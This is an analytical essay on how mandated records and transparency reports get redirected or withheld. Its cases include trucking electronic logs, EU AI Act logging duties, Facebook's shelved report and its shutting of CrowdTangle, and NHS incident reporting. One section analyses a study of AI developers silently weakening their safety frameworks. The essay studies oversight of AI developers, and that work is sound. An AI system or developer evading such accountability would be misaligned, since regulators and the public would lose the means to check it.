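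Some drivers have done well under the new system. Paul Marhoefer, the trucker who interviewed Levy for Overdrive, said he had received about seven raises since electronic logs came in. Levy doesn't want to abolish the devices. She thinks the devices could help truckers by measuring the unpaid hours they lose at loading docks, and she has met companies that don't collect all the data available to them.

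### Fewer violations, more speeding

The mandate made drivers follow the hours rules more closely. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* summarises a study by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, who examined four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small carriers, most of which installed the devices only when they had to, with eight large ones that had installed them years earlier. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate.

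The same carriers had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. A driver running late could once drive longer and falsify his logbook afterwards. When he could no longer do that, he could still make up time by driving faster. The researchers note that earlier work found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger one between unsafe driving and fatal crashes, so this could have been a bad trade.

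It is uncertain how much of the extra speeding the devices caused. Eight large fleets are an imperfect comparison for thousands of one-truck businesses, which might respond differently to a busy year for freight. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* dates enforcement from April 2018, so the study period covers only its first five months. Some of the fall in hours violations may also reflect weaker inspections. Levinson, summarising Levy's research, explains that officers used to take a logbook through the window and look for inconsistencies. With electronic logs, they had to climb into the cab and work through the record with the driver, and they did fewer and less effective checks.

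Levy also notes that deaths in truck crashes reached a thirty-year high after the mandate, but a national total can rise for many reasons. Researchers have not detected the forecast reduction of 1,844 crashes a year. FreightWaves reports that the US government cannot confirm that the mandate made roads safer.

This failure makes the surveillance harder to justify, since drivers accepted it in exchange for a benefit that may not exist, but the failure isn't evidence of capture.

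### The ban on harassment

In 1988, long before most trucks had monitoring devices, Congress required any rule mandating them to "ensure that the devices are not used to harass vehicle operators". The law's next sentence lets companies use the devices to monitor productivity.

In 2010 FMCSA issued a rule that would have required a company to fit electronic recorders in all of its trucks for two years if more than 10% of the logs checked in a single review broke the hours rules. Three drivers and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association sued, and in August 2011 the Seventh Circuit threw the rule out. The court said the agency should have explained where productivity monitoring ends and harassment begins, how much harassment already occurred, and what would prevent it once a recorder could send data to an employer at any moment. The word "harass" appeared only once in the rulemaking,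 in a passage on its legal basis. FMCSA's lawyer told the judges that companies would use the recorders only to monitor productivity, although their stated purpose in the rule was to monitor safety, not productivity.

Congress ordered a general mandate the following year, and FMCSA's 2015 rule included several protections for drivers. Drivers can see their own records without asking their employer. A device that makes noise must mute itself when the driver is in the sleeper berth or let the driver mute it. Drivers can also file written harassment complaints, and FMCSA can fine the company.

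However, the definition of harassment is narrow. The company must have used information from the device, or from technology inseparable from it, to do something it knew or should have known would make the driver break the hours rules or drive while ill or fatigued. FMCSA can impose the fine only if it also finds that such a violation took place. This gives the driver in the storm little protection. The company can't be fined for harassment if he stays in his bunk, however many messages the dispatcher sends, and if he gives in and drives, he has a case only by reporting that he drove when he shouldn't have.

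The drivers' association challenged this rule too and lost. McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Denies Challenge to FMCSA Electronic Logging Device Rule* (2016) reports that the court held FMCSA had done enough to protect drivers from harassment. The ruling covered only the regulator's legal duty, so it doesn't show how dispatchers behave.

The clause on productivity makes it harder to call all of this capture. Congress allowed companies to track fuel use and speed, so that tracking is permitted function creep. It is redirection, however, when a dispatcher uses a record of rest to overrule a driver who says he is tired, because that works directly against the purpose of the hours rules. Messages document this practice, but nobody has shown how common it is. The employer is the right party to hold responsible, because the hours rules bind companies as well as drivers, and FMCSA expects companies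 to verify that their drivers comply.

### Devices that certified themselves

Redirection requires an accurate log. Some companies and drivers would prefer an inaccurate one, and FMCSA's approval process made it easier to get. Under the 2015 rule, a manufacturer registered its product on FMCSA's website and certified that it met the specifications. FMCSA published a test procedure, but manufacturers didn't have to use it. Their customers were the trucking companies whose drivers' hours the devices would record.

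In December 2025 FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of how it vets electronic logging devices. Lockridge (2025) reports in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* that the change followed growing complaints about faked logs and unscrupulous suppliers. FMCSA had removed 25 devices from its list that year, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*, and admitted that its old process had let suppliers re-register revoked devices. Staff will check technical specifications and photographs before listing a device and, according to CDLLife, compare each application with earlier ones, including those for revoked devices. The announcement gave no starting date, and FMCSA still doesn't require independent laboratory testing.

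A device that lets a company rewrite its drivers' hours gives false assurance, because an inspector has more reason to trust a clean electronic record than a paper one. The documented removals show only that the devices failed to meet federal requirements, not that anyone used them to cheat.

The changes in 2026 were smaller. FMCSA's *Rescinding the Requirement for Electronic Logging Device Operator's Manual* ended the requirement to keep the device's manual in the truck. In May, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) listed affirming the exemption for trucks from before model year 2000 as one of the department's achievements. Drivers of these trucks must still follow the hours rules but may record their hours on paper.

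### Logs of people who work with AI

When an AI system helps decide who gets a loan or a job, a mistake may go unnoticed for months. Investigators then need a record of the system's inputs and outputs and of what the operator did next, and that record also shows how the operator works.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, the same period for which American trucking companies keep drivers' logs. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must also identify the staff who verified the results. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the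 workers will be subject to it.

None of these duties applies yet, so there is no record of how the legal duty to keep these logs works in practice. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs.

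An employer could redirect logs of AI use against its own staff. At a hypothetical bank, loan officers see an AI system's recommendation and can accept or override it. The log records what the system recommended, what the officer decided and how long she took. A regulator needs all of this to find out whether the officers are really checking the system. But the bank's managers could use the same log to rank officers by speed and to question anyone who overrides the system more often than her colleagues do. Officers who understand the ranking will soon start approving recommendations without reading them. The log will still show a human decision on every loan, which will give a regulator who relies on it false assurance that people are supervising the system.

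The trucking study gives some reason to take this seriously, because there too drivers improved on what the device measured and got worse on something else. But the study is only about trucking, so it supports an argument about AI logs and does not document any misuse of them.

European workers would have some protections that American truckers lack. EU data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, and the AI Act treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk in their own right. But that classification wouldn't cover a manager who ranks loan officers with an ordinary spreadsheet, because a spreadsheet isn't an AI system. The duty to notify covers workers who are "subject to" a high-risk system, and it is unclear whether this includes someone who merely operates one. Even a worker who is notified may be unable to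 do anything about the monitoring.

The act's logging duty also leaves out most of the AI that people use at work, such as general assistants that draft emails or code. Employers may log how staff use these tools anyway, for security or billing. These logs can reveal far more than a truck's mileage does, because people ask an assistant about things they don't understand, and a worker might ask how to word a complaint about her manager. The model's internal state may also reveal things about her that she never typed.

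Employers don't need a legal mandate to score their staff. Levy mentions a hospice chaplain whose employer tracked her location and gave her points based on how long she spent with dying patients. But a mandate gives employers a reason to install the equipment and an answer to anyone who objects. Levy expects the pattern to spread from trucking to other regulated industries, including finance and agriculture.

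She suggests separating the record that the law requires from the systems managers use, an idea she takes from the legal scholars Paul Ohm and Brett Frischmann, and deleting data that regulators don't need. American regulators discussed a limit of this kind for trucks but did not adopt it. For AI logs, a bank could replace each officer's name with a code and let only an investigator match the two. In a branch with three loan officers, though, a manager could probably work out who was who. Deletion has a drawback too, because an investigator who wants to know why the bank refused someone a loan may need the same details that would let a manager rank the staff.

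## Transparency reports: social platforms and AI safety frameworks

A transparency report is a company's account of its own conduct, such as how many posts it removed or which ones its users saw most. The company usually decides what to count, which months to cover and whether to publish at all. Trucking companies have much less freedom with drivers' logs, because the law requires the logs and a device connected to the engine writes part of the record. Outsiders can check a transparency report only if they have data from another source, and Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has often controlled that data too.

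### The report Facebook shelved

On 18 August 2021 Facebook published its first report on the content Americans viewed most on its site, covering April to June. The most popular posts were mostly harmless things like recipes and cute animals. Guy Rosen, a vice president, said Facebook was on a journey to become "by far the most transparent platform on the internet".

Two days later the New York Times revealed that Facebook had written an earlier report, covering January to March, and withheld it. The most viewed link in that period was a newspaper story about a Florida doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nearly 54 million American users had seen it, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021). At the time, the White House was criticising Facebook for doing too little about vaccine misinformation.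 Internal emails obtained by the Times show that executives held the report back because it would look bad for the company, according to *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, Qatar Tribune's reprint of the Times story.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different reason, saying the company had wanted to make "key fixes to the system". He also conceded, "We're guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company." Facebook released the report the day after the Times published its story. Stone's link to it later expired, but Hendrix (2021), in *Document*, put a copy online.

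The newspaper story was accurate and noted that nobody had found a link between the vaccine and the doctor's death, so the shelved report didn't prove that Facebook was spreading falsehoods. But several accounts that regularly cast doubt on vaccines had shared the story, and anyone arguing about Facebook's role in the pandemic would have wanted to know how widely it had been shared, which for months only Facebook knew. This was withholding, and the evidence of intent is unusually good. Still, it concerned a single report and ended as soon as a newspaper found out, so it wasn't capture, which requires lasting use.

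### CrowdTangle and its replacement

CJR's *Facebook “transparency report” turns out to be anything but* (2021) interpreted the August report as a response to Kevin Roose, a Times columnist who had been tracking popular posts on the site. Journalists could track posts with CrowdTangle, an analytics tool Facebook had bought in 2016. For years they cited its figures as proof that Facebook's algorithms favoured highly political content. Facebook objected that CrowdTangle didn't measure how many people had seen a post. This was fair, because a post can attract many angry comments without reaching many people.

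But instead of fixing CrowdTangle, Facebook stopped investing in it and stopped accepting new users, and the tool became less reliable, as OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024) reports. Facebook closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before an American presidential election. An open letter from Mozilla, quoted in Fortune (2024), called CrowdTangle a "lifeline" for understanding how disinformation and voter suppression spread on Facebook.

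Meta replaced it with the Meta Content Library. Researchers must apply for access through a consortium at the University of Michigan. Academics and people at non-profits can get access, but most journalists can't. According to Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024), Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, suggested that journalists use commercial products such as NewsWhip.

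In a letter to American senators, Meta defended the library as the richer source. Researchers can search more than 100 data fields, filter posts by view count and study comments, and they do more detailed work in a virtual "clean room" that protects users' data. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) adds that the library helps the company meet new legal requirements on sharing data. These are improvements, but most of the people who had used CrowdTangle to embarrass Facebook were journalists, and they lost access. Academics can use the library, but they rarely publish quickly enough to affect a current debate.

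The library also leaves out much of what users see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran fake accounts that scrolled through Instagram before the 2024 American election and TikTok before the 2025 German one. They saved over 4,000 recommended posts, then looked for them in the tools that Meta and TikTok offer researchers. Across the two companies, up to about half of the posts and up to about 83% of the accompanying data were missing. For one Instagram post, the platform sent the user's browser 236 pieces of data. Researchers could get 100 of them by querying the library with code and 14 through its web page.

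The library gives posts new identifiers, so the researchers had to match them indirectly and may have missed some Instagram posts that were there. Both companies have since changed their rules. The study also didn't compare the library with CrowdTangle, so it doesn't show which was better. CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* reports that a joint investigation by Proof News and Columbia's Tow Center found the library less transparent and less accessible than CrowdTangle.

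In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaking their duty under EU law to give researchers access to public data. In November 2026 it accepted binding promises from Meta on a different part of the case. Its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* covers how users report illegal posts and appeal against Meta's decisions, but does not mention researchers.

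CrowdTangle is a more likely case of capture than the shelved report, because journalists have not regained access. But there are no leaked emails in this case, and Meta had good reasons to want a tool that counted views and protected privacy, though those reasons don't explain why it shut journalists out.

### The advertising researchers

Researchers at New York University tried to avoid depending on Facebook's data through a project called the Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the project and the people running it.

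Clark (2021), a product management director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. Clark wrote that the extension copied data in breach of the site's rules, evaded its detection systems and collected information about people who had never agreed to take part. Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the extension. The researchers also declined Facebook's offer of its own data on how advertisers targeted people in the 2020 election. Clark added that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

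That order came from a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, over claims that Facebook had misled users about privacy. The FTC had tightened the order after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. Readers of Clark's post could easily have concluded that the order left Facebook no choice.

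The order did leave Facebook a choice, as the FTC said within days. Levine (2021), then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He complained that Facebook had given the agency no warning, although the company's general counsel had promised "timely, transparent communication" only a week earlier. He hoped that Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". By then Facebook had conceded the legal point. ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* reports that Facebook told Wired the researchers had broken the company's own privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order.

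Facebook had some reason to worry about privacy, since Cambridge Analytica had got its data through an academic's app. But senators pointed out in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2021) that independent researchers had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the advertisement. Both sides could be right if the advertisement itself displayed somebody's name. Facebook's offer of its own data didn't serve the project's purpose, because nobody can use data that Facebook selects to find out what Facebook has left out.

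Facebook shut out the Ad Observatory rather than capturing it, since it never controlled the project. To justify this, Facebook cited an FTC order meant to protect users from Facebook. Levine's letter corrected the claim but didn't restore the researchers' accounts, because the FTC doesn't settle disputes between Facebook and outsiders.

### Safety frameworks and how they change

AI developers publish transparency reports too, such as the system cards that describe a new model's tests and known risks. They also publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describe how the developer will test for them, and commit the developer to act if a model crosses one. In its 2025 framework, for example, Meta promised not to release a model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's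 is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Outsiders can compare what a developer does with what it promised, but the developer can rewrite the promise. If it weakens a commitment it was about to break, and nobody notices, it will appear to have kept its word. A developer can also have good reasons to revise its framework. The first frameworks came out when nobody knew much about testing for these risks, and a developer may find that a test doesn't work. Readers can judge those reasons only if they know what has changed.

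In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often AI developers disclose changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its changes. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu looked for each old commitment's counterpart in the new text, then for commitments that were new. This produced 710 commitments to classify.

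A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Turning "will" into "may" is material, but renumbering a paragraph isn't. Zhu then classified material changes by what a reader would learn from the developer's account of the revision alone, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is *announced* if that reader would know that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account names the commitment or its general subject but not the direction or substance of the change. It is *silent* if the account doesn't identify the change at all.

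If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, then:

strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M

lenient silent revision rate = S / M

Suppose a developer makes four material changes. It starts testing its models every three months instead of every six and sets up a safety committee, and its changelog states both. It changes a promise that outside experts will test each model to say only that they may, which the changelog describes as "updating our approach to outside testing". It also drops a promise to publish its test results, without mentioning it anywhere. M is 4, P is 1 and S is 1, so the strict rate is 2/4, or 50%, and the lenient rate is 1/4, or 25%.

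### What Zhu found

Developers had published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were only partially announced. Silent changes therefore made up 30% of the total (the lenient rate), and silent and partially announced changes together made up 64% (the strict rate).

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakenings silent (strict) | Strengthenings silent (strict) |
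|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
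| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The next version has only a clause that lets OpenAI use outside evaluators if it chooses, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It later deleted the figure and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counts this change as partially announced because the announcement did mention the definitions, though a reader would probably have guessed that they had become more precise, not less.

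Developers sometimes changed a framework without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file with one that covered only models that exceeded the most capable ones available, and no longer those that matched them.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Weakenings were also more often silent than strengthenings, at 70% compared with 52% under the strict standard. This was true in seven of the eight revisions with an account, though in one of the seven the gap was only two percentage points.

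The 75% figure is the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them, so it does not by itself show that frameworks are getting weaker overall. It leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes, though that would be too generous to the developers because a new commitment can be vague or optional. Zhu also counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening. Without these mixed cases, the 75% share falls to 70%.

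### How far to trust the figures

A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the initial coding of all 710 commitments. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the remaining 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Claude models also ran the later reliability checks, and no other human classified the changes independently. Using Anthropic's model to grade Anthropic's promises is also awkward, although Zhu published the data, so anyone can look for bias.

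The models and Zhu agreed closely on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partially was below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The strict rate is much more robust than the lenient one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

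The rates also depend on how finely one divides a commitment. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had split its promise to publish test results into three sentences, one each for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Dropping all three would count as three silent changes instead of one. M would rise to 6, the strict rate to 67% and the lenient rate to 50%, although the developer had done the same thing. Zhu tested for this by counting sections of the frameworks instead of single commitments. If one announced change is enough for a whole section to count as announced, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate 20%.

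Eight accounts from six developers are too few to show much about which kind of account works best. Blog posts did slightly worse than itemised changelogs, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There is also no comparison with other industries, so a bank or a drug company might do no better.

### Marked-up revisions

Anthropic has shown that a company can revise its policy without making silent changes. For five revisions of its policy, it published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. If Anthropic had published only its changelog and version history for that revision, two of the five changes would have been silent under the strict standard.

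A redline scores zero almost by definition, since it shows every edit. It doesn't mark which edits matter, and for two of the five changes Anthropic didn't state in anything it published whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. But a patient reader can work that out.

Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its biggest revision, version 3.0 in February 2026. It explained the main change candidly and at length, which was to give up its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. But it didn't mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers can't check the document's published changelog against the old texts.

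### Intent or ordinary drafting

Ordinary drafting could explain why changelogs leave out many changes. The people who write a changelog describe the changes they had in mind, theme by theme, and may not notice every sentence that changed. Zhu connects this with structural secrecy, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Under structural secrecy, specialists each see their own part of an organisation, and nobody sees how all the small departures add up.

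Carelessness of this kind should hide strengthenings as often as weakenings, but under the strict standard weakenings were hidden more often. Zhu thinks the gap fits better with another idea from sociology, that organisations show outsiders rules that differ from what they do. Such an organisation would talk more about the rules it adds than the ones it relaxes. Zhu's test found odds of about one in 45 of a gap this large arising by chance, but it treats every change as independent. Changes in the same revision usually have the same authors, so a gap this large is more likely to arise by chance than the test suggests.

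The gap also nearly disappears under the lenient standard, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers mentioned the subject of a change about as often in both cases, but they left out its direction more often when the commitment had got weaker (37% of the time, against 22%). Microsoft, for instance, used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to every twelve months and described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A developer can write a sentence like that without planning to deceive anyone, because people describe improvements plainly and use words like "adjusting" when the news is less welcome.

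Companies openly disclosed some of the most embarrassing changes. Meta recorded in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and Anthropic defended at length the removal of its pause promise. A company trying to hide weakened commitments would have hidden these first. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and nobody has published internal emails like the ones about Facebook's shelved report. The unannounced changes are documented, but the claim of capture still rests on argument.

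Unannounced changes to a safety framework can still mislead people without anyone intending it. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with the current framework will accept every weakened commitment as the new standard, and may give false assurance by truthfully reporting that the developer complies. This is easier to prevent than a police department's refusal to release video, because anyone who has saved the old version can compare it with the new one. The comparison depends on someone having kept a copy, and Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive.

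### Promises without evidence

Even if a company never changes its framework, it may not follow it. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, including to test their models, protect them from theft and report on their risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

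A company could score low without breaking its word, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and it may have had good reasons not to discuss the rest. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and others hardly develop models at all. But the White House set up no way to check, so the public can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has taken any precautions.

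Developers have been disclosing less overall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on what they reveal about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025. That edition added new questions and companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

### What the law requires

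Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must review the framework every year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reasons for redacting it allow.

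The law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the developer still writes the promise. A developer that no longer wants to meet a commitment can change it, explain why and comply with the new text. The law doesn't define a material modification or require the justification to list what has changed. A company could give sincere reasons for "making our safeguards more flexible" without saying which safeguards it had changed.

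The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A changelog that described a weakened commitment as a strengthened one might break that rule. But only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

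The EU asks for somewhat more. According to Zhu, its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once a year and to write a changelog for each update, explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. But a changelog can describe the changes in general terms, as many in Zhu's study did.

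It is too early to judge the effect of either set of rules. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are far too few to show a trend. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, and a redline would make the list easy to check. The AI Office already receives each update, so it could compare the versions and publish the list itself without a new law.

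## Incident reports: hospital wards and AI incident databases

An incident report usually starts with one person who saw something go wrong, whereas a transparency report covers what a company has decided to count. For example, a nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug describes the mistake so that her hospital can prevent a repeat.

Reports of near misses matter as much as reports of harm. Suppose a hospital pharmacy stocks two drugs in nearly identical boxes. A nurse picks up the wrong one, notices at the bedside and goes back for the right one. The patient is fine, and nobody else will know about the mistake unless she reports it. If five nurses report the same mistake, the pharmacy can move one of the boxes before the mix-up kills somebody. But each nurse has to admit the mistake to her employer.

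### "I'm going to Datix you"

Many hospitals and clinics in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) collect these reports with software called Datix. A staff member fills in a form about what happened and how much harm it did. A manager reviews the form and decides what to do. Healthcare organisations in England and Wales also send reports, without the reporter's name, to a national database.

Hospital staff use "Datix", the name of an incident-reporting software product, as a verb. Hazan, a former chief executive of the company, writes in *I'm going to Datix you* that health workers keep hearing that threat from colleagues, and that Datix has become associated with fear and blame. Nursing Standard's *Weaponised incident reporting and what to do to prevent it* warns that a colleague could "Datix" you for having frightening eyebrows or eating somebody else's chocolates.

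These accounts come from social media and the nursing press, and nobody has counted the threats. There is, however, a good count of a related measure, how often incident reports blame a person. For *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports*, Cooper, Edwards and colleagues (2017) took a random sample of reports from the national database, which then held 14 million. The sample ran from April 2005 to September 2013 and covered primary care, mostly family doctors and community nurses. After discarding reports that were too vague or off the subject, they had 2,148. They coded a report as containing blame if its writer judged a person to be at fault. Reports that described only a system failure did not count as blame, and neither did doubtful cases.

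By this measure 975 reports, or 45%, contained blame. In 894 of those, the reporter blamed someone else or passed on one person's blame of another. Only 28 reporters blamed themselves.

A report can blame a colleague without being malicious. One report described a dying patient who arrived at an emergency department with a morphine pump. A doctor took the pump down, leaving the patient in a lot of pain. The reporter called this "TOTALLY UNACCEPTABLE" and complained of the doctor's ignorance. The anger is understandable and the danger was real, but the hospital would learn more by asking why a doctor on that shift didn't know about these pumps, and whether the next doctor would.

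Blame was most common where care passed between teams. It appeared in 82% of the 33 reports on discharging patients, but in only 19% of the 381 on pressure ulcers, which staff report routinely. It was also more common when the patient came to no harm. This suggests that some staff use the form to complain about other departments, although people may report a harmless event only when it has annoyed them. The study is old and didn't cover hospital wards, so we can't tell from it how often nurses there threaten each other.

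Fear of blame seems to discourage staff from reporting incidents. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to*, a review of 19 articles on the English NHS, lists a culture of blame among the barriers to reporting, along with lack of time and feedback. In one of the reviewed studies, many mental health workers believed reports were mainly meant to establish whom to blame. Ambulance staff in another study said things had improved. Cooper and colleagues cite an estimate that reporting systems pick up only 7% to 15% of the events that harm hospital patients.

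A nurse who threatens to report a colleague has not captured the incident reporting system, because she doesn't control it. Her hospital may benefit if the threat stops the colleague from reporting problems, but that benefit is a side effect unless managers encourage such threats.

### Reports that managers downgrade

Managers control the reporting system, so what they do with reports is closer to capture. In RCNi's *Datix abuse*, nurses say managers often ignore or downgrade their reports, in some cases particularly those about unsafe staffing or the protection of vulnerable patients.

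The manager would have reason to be sensitive about staffing reports. Moving a box of drugs costs nothing, but acting on a report that two nurses were looking after thirty patients requires money, and the report is also evidence that the hospital knew about the shortage. If he changes "moderate harm" to "no harm", the report stays in the system but may drop out of the figures that the hospital's directors see. They could then conclude from a falling number of harmful incidents that the wards were getting safer.

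Some downgrades are honest, since a nurse who files a report at the end of a bad shift may overestimate the harm. Identifying the honest ones would require comparing the original gradings with the final ones and with what happened to the patients, which the articles on Datix don't do. RCNi's *Datix denial* adds that reporting works well in organisations that are prepared to act on reports.

The best-known case of ignored warnings comes from Stafford Hospital, where a public inquiry reported in 2013 on years of neglect. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, had raised concerns roughly a hundred times, and colleagues threatened her for it. One hospital can't show how often such warnings are ignored.

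Patients' complaints can be used to check what staff report. *Getting the whole story* examined 446 events that appeared in both complaints and staff reports, and in 204 of them the two sides disagreed about the cause. After one fall, staff wrote that the patient had kept walking around despite several attempts to put him back in bed. The patient wrote that "the nurse refused to help me go to the toilet". Either account could be right, but a hospital that read only the staff's version would look for ways to keep patients in bed and could miss that it needed another nurse.

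Managers' neglect of reports is therefore documented, mostly by the people who filed them. If managers downgrade reports to keep their figures clean, those figures give false assurance. The filers' accounts make this plausible, but they don't establish the motive or how often it happens.

### Why pilots report to NASA

American aviation tried to solve the problem of trust by giving the reports to a third party. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

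The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which cannot punish them, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

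A reporter puts her name on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts may call her with questions, but then they date-stamp the strip, send it back to her, and remove from the report any details that could identify her. The anonymized reports go into a database that anyone can search. NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names still attached, but the FAA's rules forbid it to use any other report to punish the reporter. The FAA can still open a case if an inspector learns of the same event from radar data or a controller.

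The date stamp is useful then. If the FAA finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she:

- broke the rule inadvertently
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and did not show a lack of competence
- has had no other violation in the past five years
- filed her report within ten days of the event, or of learning about it.

The violation still goes on the pilot's record, and her airline can still discipline her because the promise binds only the FAA. But a pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude and suspects a controller noticed still has a strong reason to report it to NASA that evening. An NHS nurse who makes a mistake gets no such protection, and the first person to read her report may be the manager who sets her shifts.

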